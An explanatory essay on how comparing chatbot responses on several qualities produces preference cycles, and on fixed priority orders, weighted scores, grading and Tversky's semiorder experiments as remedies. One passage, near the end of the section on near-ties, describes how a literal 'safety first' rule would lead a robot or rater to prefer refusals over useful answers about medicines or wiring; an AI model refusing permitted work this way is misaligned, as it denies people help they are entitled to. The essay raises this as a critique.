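# Fixed priority orders in annotation guidelines as a remedy for preference cycles

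## How comparing responses on several qualities produces preference cycles

Annotation guidelines are the written instructions that AI developers give to people who compare chatbot responses. Developers use these people's judgments to train and rank chatbots. A comparison usually involves several qualities, such as safety, honesty, helpfulness and style, and the better response on one quality is often the worse on another. A rater who weighs these qualities against each other separately for each pair can end up preferring response A to B, B to C, and C to A. This pattern is called a preference cycle, and it doesn't show which of the three responses is best.

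One remedy for preference cycles is to write a fixed order of attributes into the guidelines, for example safety first, then honesty, then helpfulness, then style. Under a strict priority order, also called a lexicographic order, raters choose the response that is better on the highest-priority attribute where the two differ, however slightly. A strict order cannot produce a cycle as long as each response keeps the same grades from one comparison to the next, but it overrules some verdicts that raters would otherwise give.

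### From verdicts to scores

To collect preference data, a developer picks a prompt, has one or more models write responses to it, and shows a rater two of the responses along with the guidelines. The rater may be a person or a language model, called an AI judge. The rater chooses A, B or, where the guidelines allow it, a tie. If there are more than two responses, the developer can ask for a ranking or have them compared in pairs. Three responses make three pairs, and five make ten. The pairs may reach a rater at different times or go to different people, so the verdicts can form a cycle without anyone noticing.

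The circle causes trouble at the next step. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training on such data, the developer fits a reward model, which gives each response a single score r. Training then pushes the chatbot toward responses with high scores. The usual link between scores and verdicts is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

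Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning, a one-point lead gives it about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%.

To reproduce a cycle, as Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) point out in *REBEL*, the reward model would have to satisfy three inequalities at once:

r(A) > r(B)

r(B) > r(C)

r(C) > r(A)

If A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, no score r can match all three preferences. The first two put r(A) above r(C), and the third puts it below. Replacing σ with another curve would not help, because the obstacle is giving each response a single score. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, for majority preferences without ties, a score that puts every majority winner above its loser exists if and only if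 the preferences contain no cycle. They also proved that any set of responses with a longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to one verdict for each pair in a three-response cycle gives all three responses the same score. The score gaps around the cycle must add up to zero, and under that constraint the likelihood of the verdicts is highest when every gap is zero. The model then predicts a 50% chance of either response winning in each pair, even though the verdicts were firm. In real training, one network scores many responses at once, so the scores may not end up equal, but the cyclic verdicts still push them closer together.

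Some researchers would rather keep the cycles and drop the single score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits each preference into a difference between two scores and a separate cyclic term, which can represent a rock-paper-scissors pattern. This makes sense if cycles carry information about what people want, but if they are mostly a by-product of how raters compare responses, it makes sense to put a priority order in the guidelines. The simplest example suggests that cycles can be such a by-product.

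### One rater, three attributes

Suppose a rater grades three responses from 1 to 3 on safety, honesty and helpfulness. Listed in that order, the grades are (3, 1, 2) for A, (2, 3, 1) for B and (1, 2, 3) for C. The rater then compares the responses two at a time and prefers the one that has the higher grade on more qualities.

| Pair | Safety | Honesty | Helpfulness | Majority of attributes | Safety first |
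|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, 3 to 2 | B, 3 to 1 | A, 2 to 1 | A | A |
| B and C | B, 2 to 1 | B, 3 to 2 | C, 3 to 1 | B | B |
| C and A | A, 3 to 1 | C, 2 to 1 | C, 3 to 2 | C | A |

The majority rule produces a cycle, while a strict priority order with safety first ranks the responses A, B, C. Both methods place A above B and B above C, but they differ on A and C. The majority rule places C higher because it is one grade better on each of two attributes, and the strict order places A higher because it is two grades better on safety.

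Any strict ranking of A, B and C must reverse at least one of the three pairwise verdicts. Putting honesty first gives the ranking B, C, A, which reverses the verdict on A and B. Putting helpfulness first gives C, A, B, which reverses the verdict on B and C. The grades don't determine which of the three verdicts was mistaken, so whoever writes the guidelines has to decide.

Like a priority order, scoring responses by a weighted total prevents cycles, provided the weights stay fixed. Under this method, a large gain on one attribute can make up for a small loss on another. With equal weights the three responses tie at 6 points each, and unequal weights will usually separate them. The majority rule can produce cycles because it counts attributes separately for each pair and ignores the size of every difference.

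In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) asked 62 college students to compare three hypothetical marriage partners, rather than responses, who differed in intelligence, beauty and wealth. The students saw only two partners at a time and could not say they were indifferent. Seventeen of them, about 27%, had cyclic preferences, and May's explanation was that they chose whichever partner was better on two of the three qualities. Most students did not cycle, even though May had designed the options to produce cycles. Some later authors also attributed the result to the lack of an indifference option.

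A rater who does not count attributes can still produce a cycle by deciding each pair on whichever attribute stands out. In the example, A beats B on safety, B beats C on honesty, and C beats A on helpfulness. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons. Huang and colleagues built cyclic triples of this kind for their experiments from UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot responses that an AI model had rated on four attributes. They chose responses that each won on a different attribute. Ordinary chatbot output therefore contains responses that can form a cycle, but a constructed dataset cannot show how often raters produce one.

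### Pooled raters and random error

Cycles also arise when a developer pools several raters' verdicts and when raters make mistakes. A priority order does less to prevent these cycles.

Pooling the rankings of three people can produce the same cycle as combining three attributes. For example, one person might rank the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each person's ranking is consistent, but two out of three people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory. The arithmetic is the same as in the table above, where ranking by safety alone, honesty alone or helpfulness alone gives exactly these orders.

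Liu and colleagues assume that no single rater's preferences form a cycle, and ask how often the majority's do. With three responses, about 6% of the possible mixes of rankings in their simulation gave a cycle. As responses are added, the chance of avoiding a cycle shrinks exponentially, so with many responses a cycle somewhere in the set is close to certain. Their proof of this assumes that at least three raters draw their rankings independently at random from distributions that never rule out any ranking. Raters who see the same glaring error will presumably agree more than this assumes.

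A shared priority order only partly solves this problem. Raters who give the same grades and apply the same order will reach the same ranking. But if raters disagree about which response is safer, the majority's preferences can form a cycle even when every rater follows the order. Something similar may happen within a single AI judge. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), a mixture of several coherent orderings can explain cycles in one model's choices.

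Random error can produce cycles even without disagreement. Suppose a rater firmly ranks A above B and B above C, but slips on each pair independently with probability e. A cycle appears if the rater slips only on A and C, or slips on both of the other pairs and gets A and C right. These cases have probabilities e(1 − e)² and e²(1 − e), which add up to e(1 − e). A 10% error rate therefore produces cycles in 9% of triples, and pure guessing produces them in 25%.

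A raw count of cycles proves little. In 1957, the sociologist Arnold Rose had 74 students judge which of two crimes was more serious, for every pair from a list of 13, and repeated the test two months later. He recorded 341 cycles in the first round and 336 in the second, but more than 90% of the first-round cycles did not recur. Those that did involved crimes that the students had placed close together. Rose concluded that careless or arbitrary answers explained most of the cycles.

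Random error does not explain all cycles. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed sets of lotteries over which an individual's preferences might cycle, and reported cycles that their checks could not attribute to transitive preferences plus random error. Because they designed the lotteries for this purpose, the result shows that such cycles exist but gives little evidence of how common they are elsewhere. For chatbots, *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) reports that 4.2% of the pattern in votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, is cyclic, compared with 2.5% from sampling noise alone. Those votes pool many users and prompts, so the excess could come from users trading one quality against another, from differences between users, or from both.

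### What published guidelines ask of raters

Published guidelines differ a great deal in how much they leave raters to weigh qualities against each other on their own. In *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert asked raters only which response was more helpful, meaning whichever answer they personally found more useful. Raters answered on a slider from 1 (A much better) to 8 (B much better). The slider had no midpoint, so a rater who saw a tie had to pick 4 or 5, either of which recorded a slight preference.

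Lambert told raters to look out for incomplete answers and for responses that promise to do the task without doing it. He did not mention safety or honesty, and he did not rank any qualities. Each rater therefore had to decide how to weigh the qualities against each other, and may have weighed them differently from pair to pair. Raters also had to pick a winner when two responses were close, which added arbitrary votes, much as it did for Rose's students.

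Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, gave their annotators something closer to a priority order. Task fulfilment was "the most important rule". If both responses met it, annotators were to compare grammar, then whether the text made sense, and then creativity, where personal preference could play a part once the other criteria were satisfied. They could also answer "Both good" or "Both bad".

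This is not quite a strict order, because the top rule works as a pass mark. Once both responses fulfil the task, grammar decides, even if one of them fulfils it rather better. Under the same guidelines, no response has to satisfy every rule, and the winner is the one that adheres to them "to the highest extent", which sounds more like weighing the rules against each other. If one response had a better answer and the other had cleaner grammar, an annotator could defend either choice from the text.

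Boubdir and colleagues report that their annotators agreed with one another about 70% of the time. If we leave out ties and assume that all the disagreement came from independent mistakes in applying one shared ranking, then 2e(1 − e) equals 30%, and the formula above puts cycles in about 15% of triples. Some of the disagreement was surely genuine, so this figure is only a rough guide to how many cycles noise could create under a ranked list of rules. Their experiments compared ways of choosing prompts and kept the guidelines fixed, so they did not test the ranking of rules.

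The most recent of these guidelines separate the attributes. For the benchmark *PRIMEAPE* (2026), Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues had annotators compare 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, the annotators gave separate verdicts on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and safety, and then a verdict on overall quality, with a written reason for each. The guidelines tell annotators to judge each attribute independently but set no order of priority for the overall verdict, which goes to the response that is most helpful and satisfactory for the user. Annotators still trade attributes off against one another in the overall verdict, but the separate verdicts record how the responses compared on each attribute.

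Annotators preferred one response on one attribute and the other response on another in just 225 pairs (10.2%). Only these pairs involve a trade-off, and a preference cycle caused by trade-offs needs at least two of them. If A is at least as good as B on every attribute, and B is at least as good as C on every attribute, then A is also at least as good as C on every attribute, so a rater has no reason to prefer C to A.

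The ties that Mikhailov and colleagues recorded also suggest which attributes would decide the verdict under a priority order. Annotators declared a tie on safety in 94.6% of pairs and on truthfulness in 72.4%, but on overall quality in only 13.8%. A strict order that put safety first would therefore move on to the next attribute for nearly all of these pairs. Safety ties were so common partly because the instructions were mostly everyday requests and news summaries, and because annotators rejected any example in which a model refused to respond. Safety would decide far more verdicts on prompts written to draw out harmful answers, so its place at the top would matter more.

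## Why a strict order cannot cycle, and what it does to near-ties

The term lexicographic comes from dictionaries, where the first letter on which two words differ decides which word comes first. Similarly, in a strict priority order, the highest-priority attribute on which two options differ decides which option is preferred.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give the formal definition. Number the attributes from the highest priority down, and write u₁(A) for how well response A does on attribute 1, u₂(A) for attribute 2, and so on. Response A ranks above B if there is an attribute k for which

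u₁(A) = u₁(B), …, uₖ₋₁(A) = uₖ₋₁(B), and uₖ(A) > uₖ(B)

Suppose two responses are graded from 1 to 5 on safety, honesty, helpfulness and style, in that order of priority, and A gets (4, 2, 5, 5) while B gets (4, 3, 1, 1). The responses are equally safe and B is one grade more honest, so B wins regardless of A's four-grade leads on helpfulness and style. Two responses tie overall only if they are equal on all four attributes.

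### The proof and its condition

Suppose a strict order places A above B and B above C, and let k be the highest-priority attribute on which the three responses are not all equal. Because the three tie on every attribute above k, A cannot be worse than B on k, or the order would place B above A. For the same reason, B cannot be worse than C on k. Since the three are not all equal on k, either A is better than B or B is better than C. A is therefore better than C on k, and the order places A above C.

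A strict order is transitive, which rules out cycles of any length. If each response in a chain ranks above the next, the first ranks above the last, so the last cannot also rank above the first, as a cycle would require.

Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, proves a general version that covers even infinitely long lists of criteria, provided each criterion is complete and transitive by itself. A criterion is complete if, for any two responses, it ranks one above the other or ranks them as equal.

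The proof above relies on this condition when it goes from "A is at least as good as B, and B as C" to "A is better than C". If a rater's safety comparisons form a cycle, the overall verdicts form the same cycle, and the lower attributes cannot break it because the rater never reaches them. This could easily happen if the guidelines treat safety as several separate concerns, such as privacy, medical advice and violence. A rater who prefers whichever response is better on more of these concerns is using the majority rule again, this time within safety.

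Ties have to be transitive too. If A and B are equally safe, and so are B and C, then A and C must be equally safe. Rules that ignore small differences fail this requirement, because two negligible gaps can add up to one that counts.

The proof also assumes that the rater uses the same order for all three pairs. The order can still vary between prompts, because raters only compare responses to the same prompt. Guidelines can therefore put honesty first for medical questions and style first for poems without creating a cycle. The order of the lower attributes can even depend on the grade that two responses share higher up. For example, honesty might come second when both responses have a safety grade of 2, and helpfulness second when both have a 5. This creates no cycle because responses with the same safety grade are all compared by the same rule, and safety decides every other pair. *Inferring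 Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) lists several methods that learn branching orders of this kind from data. The order must not depend on the particular pair, for instance on which attribute shows the most striking difference.

### Turning the order into a single score

A reward model gives each response one number, so a strict order is only useful for training if one number can express it. With four attributes and five grades on each, one number is enough:

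score = 125 × safety + 25 × honesty + 5 × helpfulness + style

Two responses can differ by at most four grades on any attribute. A response that is four grades worse on honesty, helpfulness and style loses 4 × (25 + 5 + 1) = 124 points, while one extra grade of safety gains it 125. Similarly, one grade of honesty is worth 25 points, more than the maximum difference of 24 from helpfulness and style combined, and one grade of helpfulness is worth 5 points, more than the maximum difference of 4 from style. The formula therefore ranks all 625 combinations of grades exactly as the strict order does. In the example above, A scores 580 and B scores 581.

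No smaller set of whole-number weights would work. If honesty had a weight of 24, for example, a response one grade lower on honesty could tie by scoring four grades higher on both helpfulness and style. On a fixed scale of grades, a strict order is therefore a weighted total with weights so far apart that no gain on lower priorities can make up for a loss on a higher one. It prevents cycles for the same reason that any fixed weighted total does.

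A reward model could in principle learn this score, but doing so would be hard. B's lead of one point gives it only a 73% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry formula. To predict even the narrowest win with 99% confidence, the model would have to multiply every score by about 4.6, which would put the best and worst responses nearly 2,900 points apart. Small mistakes about safety would also hide differences on the other criteria. If the model misjudges safety by a twenty-fifth of a grade, the score before scaling moves by 5 points, as much as a full grade of helpfulness.

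Training on the score also causes a problem, because it raises the chatbot's average reward, and frequent small gains can outweigh rare losses in an average. If a chatbot improves its style by four grades on every response but loses one grade of safety on 3% of them, it gains 4 points per response and loses an average of 125 × 0.03 = 3.75, so its average score rises. A developer who applied the strict order to the averages themselves would reject this change, because average safety has fallen. The weights therefore preserve the order between single responses, but not for the chatbot's behaviour as a whole.

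Shakerinava and colleagues trace this gap to continuity, an assumption in the standard theory of choice under risk. Suppose someone prefers one outcome to a second, and the second to a third. Continuity requires that some gamble between the best and the worst be exactly as good as the middle one. This assumption lets a single number represent a person's preferences between gambles. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences that don't satisfy it may need a list of numbers, compared in order of priority. Shakerinava and colleagues consider an outcome so bad that even the smallest chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. Such preferences break continuity, and no average of a single reward can express them.

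Finer grades make the weights grow quickly. With n grades on each attribute, the weights become n³, n², n and 1, so a scale from 0 to 100 needs a top weight of more than a million. On a continuous scale no weights are large enough. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that no real-valued score of any kind can reproduce a strict order over two or more continuous attributes. In *Decision Processes* (1955), his review of the book containing the proof, Suppes noted that the strict ordering of the points of a plane is complete but has no numerical representation.

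Suppose there were such a score for safety and helpfulness, with safety first. At any level of safety, a more helpful response would score higher than a less helpful one, leaving an interval between their scores. Two responses at any higher level of safety would both score above the first two, so the intervals for different levels could not overlap. Each interval would contain a fraction that no other interval contains, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of safety. But a numbered list can hold all the fractions but not all the points on a continuous scale, so the score cannot exist.

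Some score can still reproduce any transitive order over chatbot responses, because responses are finite strings of text and can all be placed in a numbered list. But a reward model may have trouble learning that score, because it learns by giving similar scores to similar responses, and two responses that differ only slightly on safety may need scores that are far apart.

One way around the problem is to learn a separate score for each level of priority. Hüyük and colleagues' method, LORI, does this by inferring several ranked reward functions from observed choices. At each level, the model gives a probability that A is significantly better, a probability that B is, and a remaining probability that the difference is too small to matter. Only that remainder passes down to the next level. The model includes a tolerance at every level because, with a tolerance of zero, the first two probabilities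 would add up to 1. Nothing would then pass down, and every reward below the top one would be irrelevant.

*SPA* (2025), a method for training language models, also starts from a strict order, with harmlessness above helpfulness. It approximates this order with pairs in which one response is preferable on both measures, because filtering on one measure and then the other can be too resource-intensive when fine-tuning a large model. A strict order and a weighted total agree on these pairs, which makes them easy to learn from but also means they contain no information about what to do when harmlessness and helpfulness conflict.

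### A near-tie on safety

Suppose response A is 0.1 points safer than B, and B is 5 points more helpful. The rater estimates the safety gap with a normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume they see the helpfulness gap exactly.

A rater who follows the strict order picks A whenever the perceived safety gap is above zero. The chance of this is Φ(0.1), or 54%, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

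A second rater weighs the two attributes, counting one point of safety as three points of helpfulness. This rater picks A only if three times the perceived safety gap is more than 5, so the perceived gap has to exceed 1.67. The true gap is only 0.1, so the error has to exceed 1.57, which happens about 6% of the time.

The table shows how likely each rater is to pick the safer response as the true safety gap grows, with B still 5 points more helpful.

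| True safety gap | Strict order | Weighing safety at three times helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 12% |
| 1 | 84% | 25% |
| 2 | 98% | 63% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 91% |

In the top row, which rater is wrong more often depends on which of two standards one accepts, and the calculation doesn't favour either. If any gain in safety outranks any gain in helpfulness, A is the right answer. The strict rater is then wrong 46% of the time and the weighing rater 94%. If a point of safety is worth three points of helpfulness, B is better by 4.7 points of helpfulness. The strict rater is then wrong 54% of the time and the weighing rater 6%.

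Even by its own standard, though, the strict order does poorly on this pair, picking the safer response only 54% of the time. If raters' errors are independent, a developer would have to average about 270 readings of the safety gap to raise that to 95%. The strict order also ignores how much the responses differ on lower-priority criteria. It would still pick the safer response 54% of the time if B were 50 points more helpful, or if A were the more helpful response.

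A reward model trained on many such verdicts would show the same indifference. The Bradley-Terry formula puts A ahead by just 0.16 points if A wins 54% of the time, and B ahead by about 2.8 if A wins 6% of the time. At 54%, the strict labels would teach the model that the two responses are nearly equal, even though one is far more helpful and barely less safe.

How often this matters depends on whether raters can record a tie, as Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators did on safety for most pairs. A form with no tie option, like Lambert's slider, would make raters choose a safer response even when they saw no difference in safety.

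Exact ties are especially rare when the top attribute is a probability of harm, since almost everything carries some risk. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a robot whose highest rule is not to kill and which is told to take the car and fetch a coffee. Driving always carries a small chance of killing someone, so under a literal reading of the rule the robot may never drive. A rater who read "safety first" the same way would prefer a refusal to almost any useful answer about medicines, ladders or electrical wiring.

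### How error brings cycles back

Random error also weakens the guarantee against cycles. Suppose three responses are equally safe. A rater who could see this would go on to compare their honesty. Instead, error makes one response in each pair look slightly safer, and under the strict order the rater must prefer it. Each verdict is then random, so the three verdicts can form a cycle.

Three coin flips have eight equally likely outcomes. Six of them are consistent rankings, one for each way of ordering three responses. The other two are cycles, one in each direction, so the rater produces a cycle one time in four. This doesn't contradict the proof, which requires safety comparisons to be transitive. They may not be if the rater makes an independent error on each pair.

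The error formula from the previous section is highest when each verdict is a coin flip, so near-ties on the deciding attribute are close to the worst case. The formula also follows from a result in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* by Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026).

Cycles become much rarer as the gaps between responses widen. Suppose three responses are evenly spaced on safety and the error has a standard deviation of 1, as before. A strict rater produces a cycle about 24.5% of the time when neighbours are 0.1 apart, 4% when they are 1 apart, and about 0.05% when they are 2 apart. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding for AI judges, whose verdicts break transitivity more often when the items are close in quality.

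Larger sets of responses are more likely to contain a cycle. If every comparison is a coin flip, the chance of at least one cycle is 62.5% with four responses and 88% with five.

Weighing the attributes can produce far fewer cycles here. Suppose the three equally safe responses score 10, 5 and 0 on helpfulness, and the rater again gives safety three times the weight of helpfulness. The same errors in perceived safety produce a cycle only about 0.3% of the time, because the gaps in helpfulness are usually large enough to outweigh them. A developer who adopts a strict order to eliminate cycles could end up with more of them if many responses are close on the top attribute and raters judge each pair afresh.

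### Grading each response once

The remedy is to have a rater grade each response on a fixed scale before anyone compares two responses, so that any error attaches to the response instead of the pair. If the rater gives a response a 4 for safety when it deserves a 3, that response keeps the 4 in every comparison. Because the ordering of numbers is transitive, the proof applies however large the errors are.

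Grading also scales well. Grading ten responses on four attributes takes 40 grades, and a strict order then decides all 45 pairs without further judgment.

The guarantee covers only consistency, so even a rater who assigned grades at random would never produce a cycle. Pokharel and colleagues describe a method that shuffles the candidates and then reports every comparison in line with the shuffled order. It is perfectly consistent within a run but completely unstable across runs. They also had three language models compare households in need of housing and patients in emergency departments. Llama was always the most consistent within a run, but Qwen gave the most stable rankings across runs. If a developer adopts grading, careless grades therefore no longer show up as cycles, and the developer would have to grade some responses twice to find them.

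The scale can be as coarse as pass or fail. Mandler shows that yes-or-no criteria can sort options into many classes, because each new question can double the number of classes. Ten well-chosen questions can produce 1,024 classes, more than the 625 combinations possible with four attributes graded on five levels each.

*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) suggests first removing any response that violates a relevant constraint on severe safety risks, deception or breaches of privacy, then weighing softer qualities, such as helpfulness and style, among the responses that remain. This is a strict order with two levels, a pass-or-fail test followed by a weighted total, so it cannot cycle as long as the constraints, pass marks and weights stay fixed. Most ordinary responses would presumably pass, so the choice between them would depend on helpfulness.

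Grades also make verdicts change abruptly at the boundaries between them. Suppose safety runs from 0 to 10 and a new grade begins at 2, 4, 6 and 8. A response at 6.1 beats one at 5.9 even if it is far less helpful, because it has a higher grade. Helpfulness may decide between responses at 6.1 and 7.9, which share a grade, although the safety gap is nine times as large. A tiny edit that raised the 5.9 response to 6.1 could reverse its verdicts against many others.

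On average, grading softens the treatment of near-ties. We again use the pair with a true safety gap of 0.1, but the rater now grades each response separately on a scale with grades two points wide. We split the earlier error equally between the two responses, assume they are equally likely to fall anywhere within a grade, and ignore the ends of the scale. The safer response then gets the higher grade about 22% of the time, and the less safe one does about 17% of the time. They share a grade the other 61% of the time, and then the more helpful response wins. A strict order on grades therefore picks the safer response about 22% of the time, compared with 54% for a strict order on the perceived gap and 6% for weighing.

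Wider grades would produce more ties and give the lower attributes more influence, but they would also hide larger differences in safety. If two responses share all four grades, the rater should record a tie. Guidelines that force a choice would make raters pick at random again, which would bring back the cycles.

### What a strict order loses against full weighing

The near-tie is only one case, and it is unfavourable to a strict order. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) tested a wide range of random decisions. They used a computer to apply each of ten decision rules, including a strict order, to 200 random problems in each of 288 conditions, or 57,600 problems in all. This technical report was followed by a journal article of the same title in 1988.

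Each problem had two, five or eight options, each with values on two, five or eight attributes. The program drew the values at random from 0 to 1,000. It also drew the attributes' weights, which were either fairly even or very uneven. In later experiments with people, for instance, one even set was 0.22, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.28, and one uneven set was 0.03, 0.02, 0.09 and 0.86. In half the conditions, the researchers removed dominated options, meaning those that another option matched or beat on every attribute, so only trade-offs were left.

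Accuracy is scored on a scale from 0 for choosing at random to 1 for full weighing, which multiplies every value by its weight and adds the results. Effort is the number of elementary operations, such as reading a value or comparing two values. The table shows results for four of the ten rules with no time limit.

| Rule | Even weights | Even weights, dominated options removed | Uneven weights | Uneven weights, dominated options removed | Operations |
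|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weighing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 160 |
| Strict order | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 60 |
| Equal weights | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 85 |
| Majority of attributes | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 140–148 |

With uneven weights, the strict order achieved 90% of full weighing's improvement over random choice, with less than half the effort. With even weights, it achieved about two-thirds. Removing dominated options barely changed its results, but it reduced the majority rule, which produced a cycle in the previous section, almost to the level of chance. A version of the strict order that treated gaps of up to 50 points as ties did slightly better than the original in only one of the four settings.

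Time limits favoured the strict order. When the researchers stopped every rule after 100 operations, full weighing scored about 0.8 in all four settings, while the strict order still scored 0.90 with uneven weights and just under 0.7 with even ones. With a limit of 50, full weighing fell to between 0.12 and 0.28, because it was often stopped before all the options had been examined. The strict order scored between 0.47 and 0.60.

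A strict order works well when one attribute matters far more than the rest, or when there is too little time to weigh everything. For four attributes with five grades each, weights of 125, 25, 5 and 1 reproduce a strict order, and they put 80% of the total weight on the top attribute. A strict order will usually agree with a developer's own weighing if the developer cares that much more about safety than about honesty, helpfulness and style, but it will often pick the wrong response if the developer cares about all four to a similar degree.

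The simulation applies only partly to chatbot comparisons. It treats full weighing as the correct answer, so its results are not evidence against the view that safety should never give way to helpfulness. It also used continuous values, and as Payne and colleagues point out, ties then almost never occur, so their strict order in effect chose the option that was best on the top attribute and ignored the others. Raters who use five grades, or who tie on safety as often as Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators did, would reach the lower attributes far more often. A strict order might then come closer to full weighing, but the simulation did not cover that case.

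## Tversky's 1969 experiments: ignoring small differences brings cycles back

A strict priority order lets a barely visible difference in safety override a large difference in helpfulness. The natural fix is to tell raters to treat two responses as equally safe when they are nearly so, and to compare them on the next attribute. The largest difference the rule ignores is called its tolerance. The rule gives sensible results for single pairs, but it can produce preference cycles even when raters make no mistakes.

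In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Amos Tversky (1969) gave the example of an employer who values intelligence far more than experience but knows that IQ scores are not perfectly reliable. If two applicants' scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer picks the one with the higher score. Otherwise the employer treats them as equally intelligent and picks the more experienced one. Tversky thought such a rule was especially appealing when information about the most important attribute is noisy. A guideline writer might want one for safety for the same reason.

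### How a tolerance produces a cycle

In 1956, R. Duncan Luce described the pattern of ties that a tolerance creates and called it a semiorder. As Birnbaum (2010) explains in *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making*, two options in a semiorder count as equal if and only if the difference between them is smaller than a threshold. A can therefore count as equal to B, and B to C, even though A and C differ by at least the threshold.

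A semiorder on one attribute cannot produce a cycle. If A is safer than B by more than the threshold, and B is safer than C by more than the threshold, then A is safer than C by more than twice the threshold. Cycles become possible when a second attribute decides the pairs whose difference on the first is too small to count. Tversky called this combination a lexicographic semiorder. Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, define it for any number of criteria. Under their definition, the better of two options is the one that ranks higher on the first criterion where they differ by more than a fixed threshold.

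Suppose a rater has graded three responses from 1 to 5. Safety comes first, with a tolerance of one grade, and helpfulness comes second.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 1 |

A and B are one grade apart on safety, so helpfulness decides and A wins. B and C are also one grade apart, and B wins on helpfulness. But C is two grades safer than A, so safety decides that pair and C wins. The rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

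Each response keeps the same grades throughout, so error doesn't cause this cycle. Grading each response once prevents cycles under a strict order, but not if the rater then ignores one-grade gaps. On a five-grade scale, tolerances of two and three grades also allow cycles. A tolerance of four prevents them, but only because no two responses can differ by more than four grades, so safety never decides a comparison.

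With a tolerance of one grade, a cycle requires three consecutive safety grades and helpfulness that falls as safety rises. If all grades were equally likely and the two attributes were independent, about 1.2% of triples would meet both conditions. Ten responses to one prompt contain 120 triples, so they would produce about 1.4 cycles on average. When the attributes conflict, so that the safer of any two responses in a triple is always the less helpful, 30% of triples form a cycle.

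Tversky pointed out that when preferences form a cycle, the winner of a series of comparisons depends on the order in which the options are compared. If the rater above starts with A and B, A wins but then loses to C, so C is the final winner. Starting with B and C makes A the final winner, and starting with A and C makes B the final winner. A developer who uses such a series to pick the best response could end up with any of the three.

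A tolerance also lets small losses build up. Tversky described a man who sets out to buy the simplest model of a car for $2,089. He adds power steering, which brings the price to $2,167, then a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64, because each extra seems cheap next to the price of the car. He ends up with a car that costs $2,593, and may then realise that he would rather have the simplest one than spend another $504. A developer who compared each new version of a chatbot only with the previous one could make the same mistake. B beats C and A beats B, so the developer would move from C to A, but the same rule ranks C above A.

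### Choosing between gambles

Tversky wanted to know whether people's choices would reliably show such cycles, so he designed options that would produce them if people followed a lexicographic semiorder. His first experiment used five gambles, each paying a sum of money with some probability and otherwise nothing.

| Gamble | Probability of winning | Payoff | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
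| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble had its own card, which showed the payoff as a number but the probability only as the black part of a disc. Small differences in probability were therefore harder to judge than small differences in payoff. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small differences in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the higher payoff, but to choose the higher probability when the gambles were far apart.

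Tversky first had 18 Harvard undergraduates compare the four neighbouring pairs and the extreme pair, a and e, three times each. They had to choose one gamble every time, and at the end they played one of their choices for real money. Eight of the 18 preferred the gamble with the higher payoff in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but preferred e to a. Tversky invited only these eight to the main experiment. They came once a week for five weeks and compared all ten pairs four times per session, or 20 times in total. He mixed in other gambles to make earlier choices harder to remember.

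Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if a student chose it more than half the time. By this measure, six of the eight students had cyclic preferences, and his statistical test rejected transitivity for five of them. One student chose gamble a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Another student told Tversky that he picked the higher payoff when the difference in probability was small and the higher probability when it was big. When Tversky asked whether this could lead to cycles, the student said he did not think so but was not sure.

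The spacing of the gambles mattered a good deal. Tversky tested 36 new students in a single session with three sets of gambles, and 13 met his entry criterion with the original set. Only six met it when he doubled the gaps in probability, perhaps because fewer of the gaps then seemed negligible. Eight met it with a set that had smaller gaps in payoff.

### Choosing between college applicants

Tversky's second experiment is closer to annotation because he told people which attribute mattered most. He asked 36 undergraduates to choose between hypothetical college applicants, using charts of the applicants' percentile ranks on intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. He told the students that intellectual ability would be the most important factor but that the others had some value too. He also warned them that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which gave them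 a reason to ignore small gaps, but he did not tell them which gaps were small enough to ignore.

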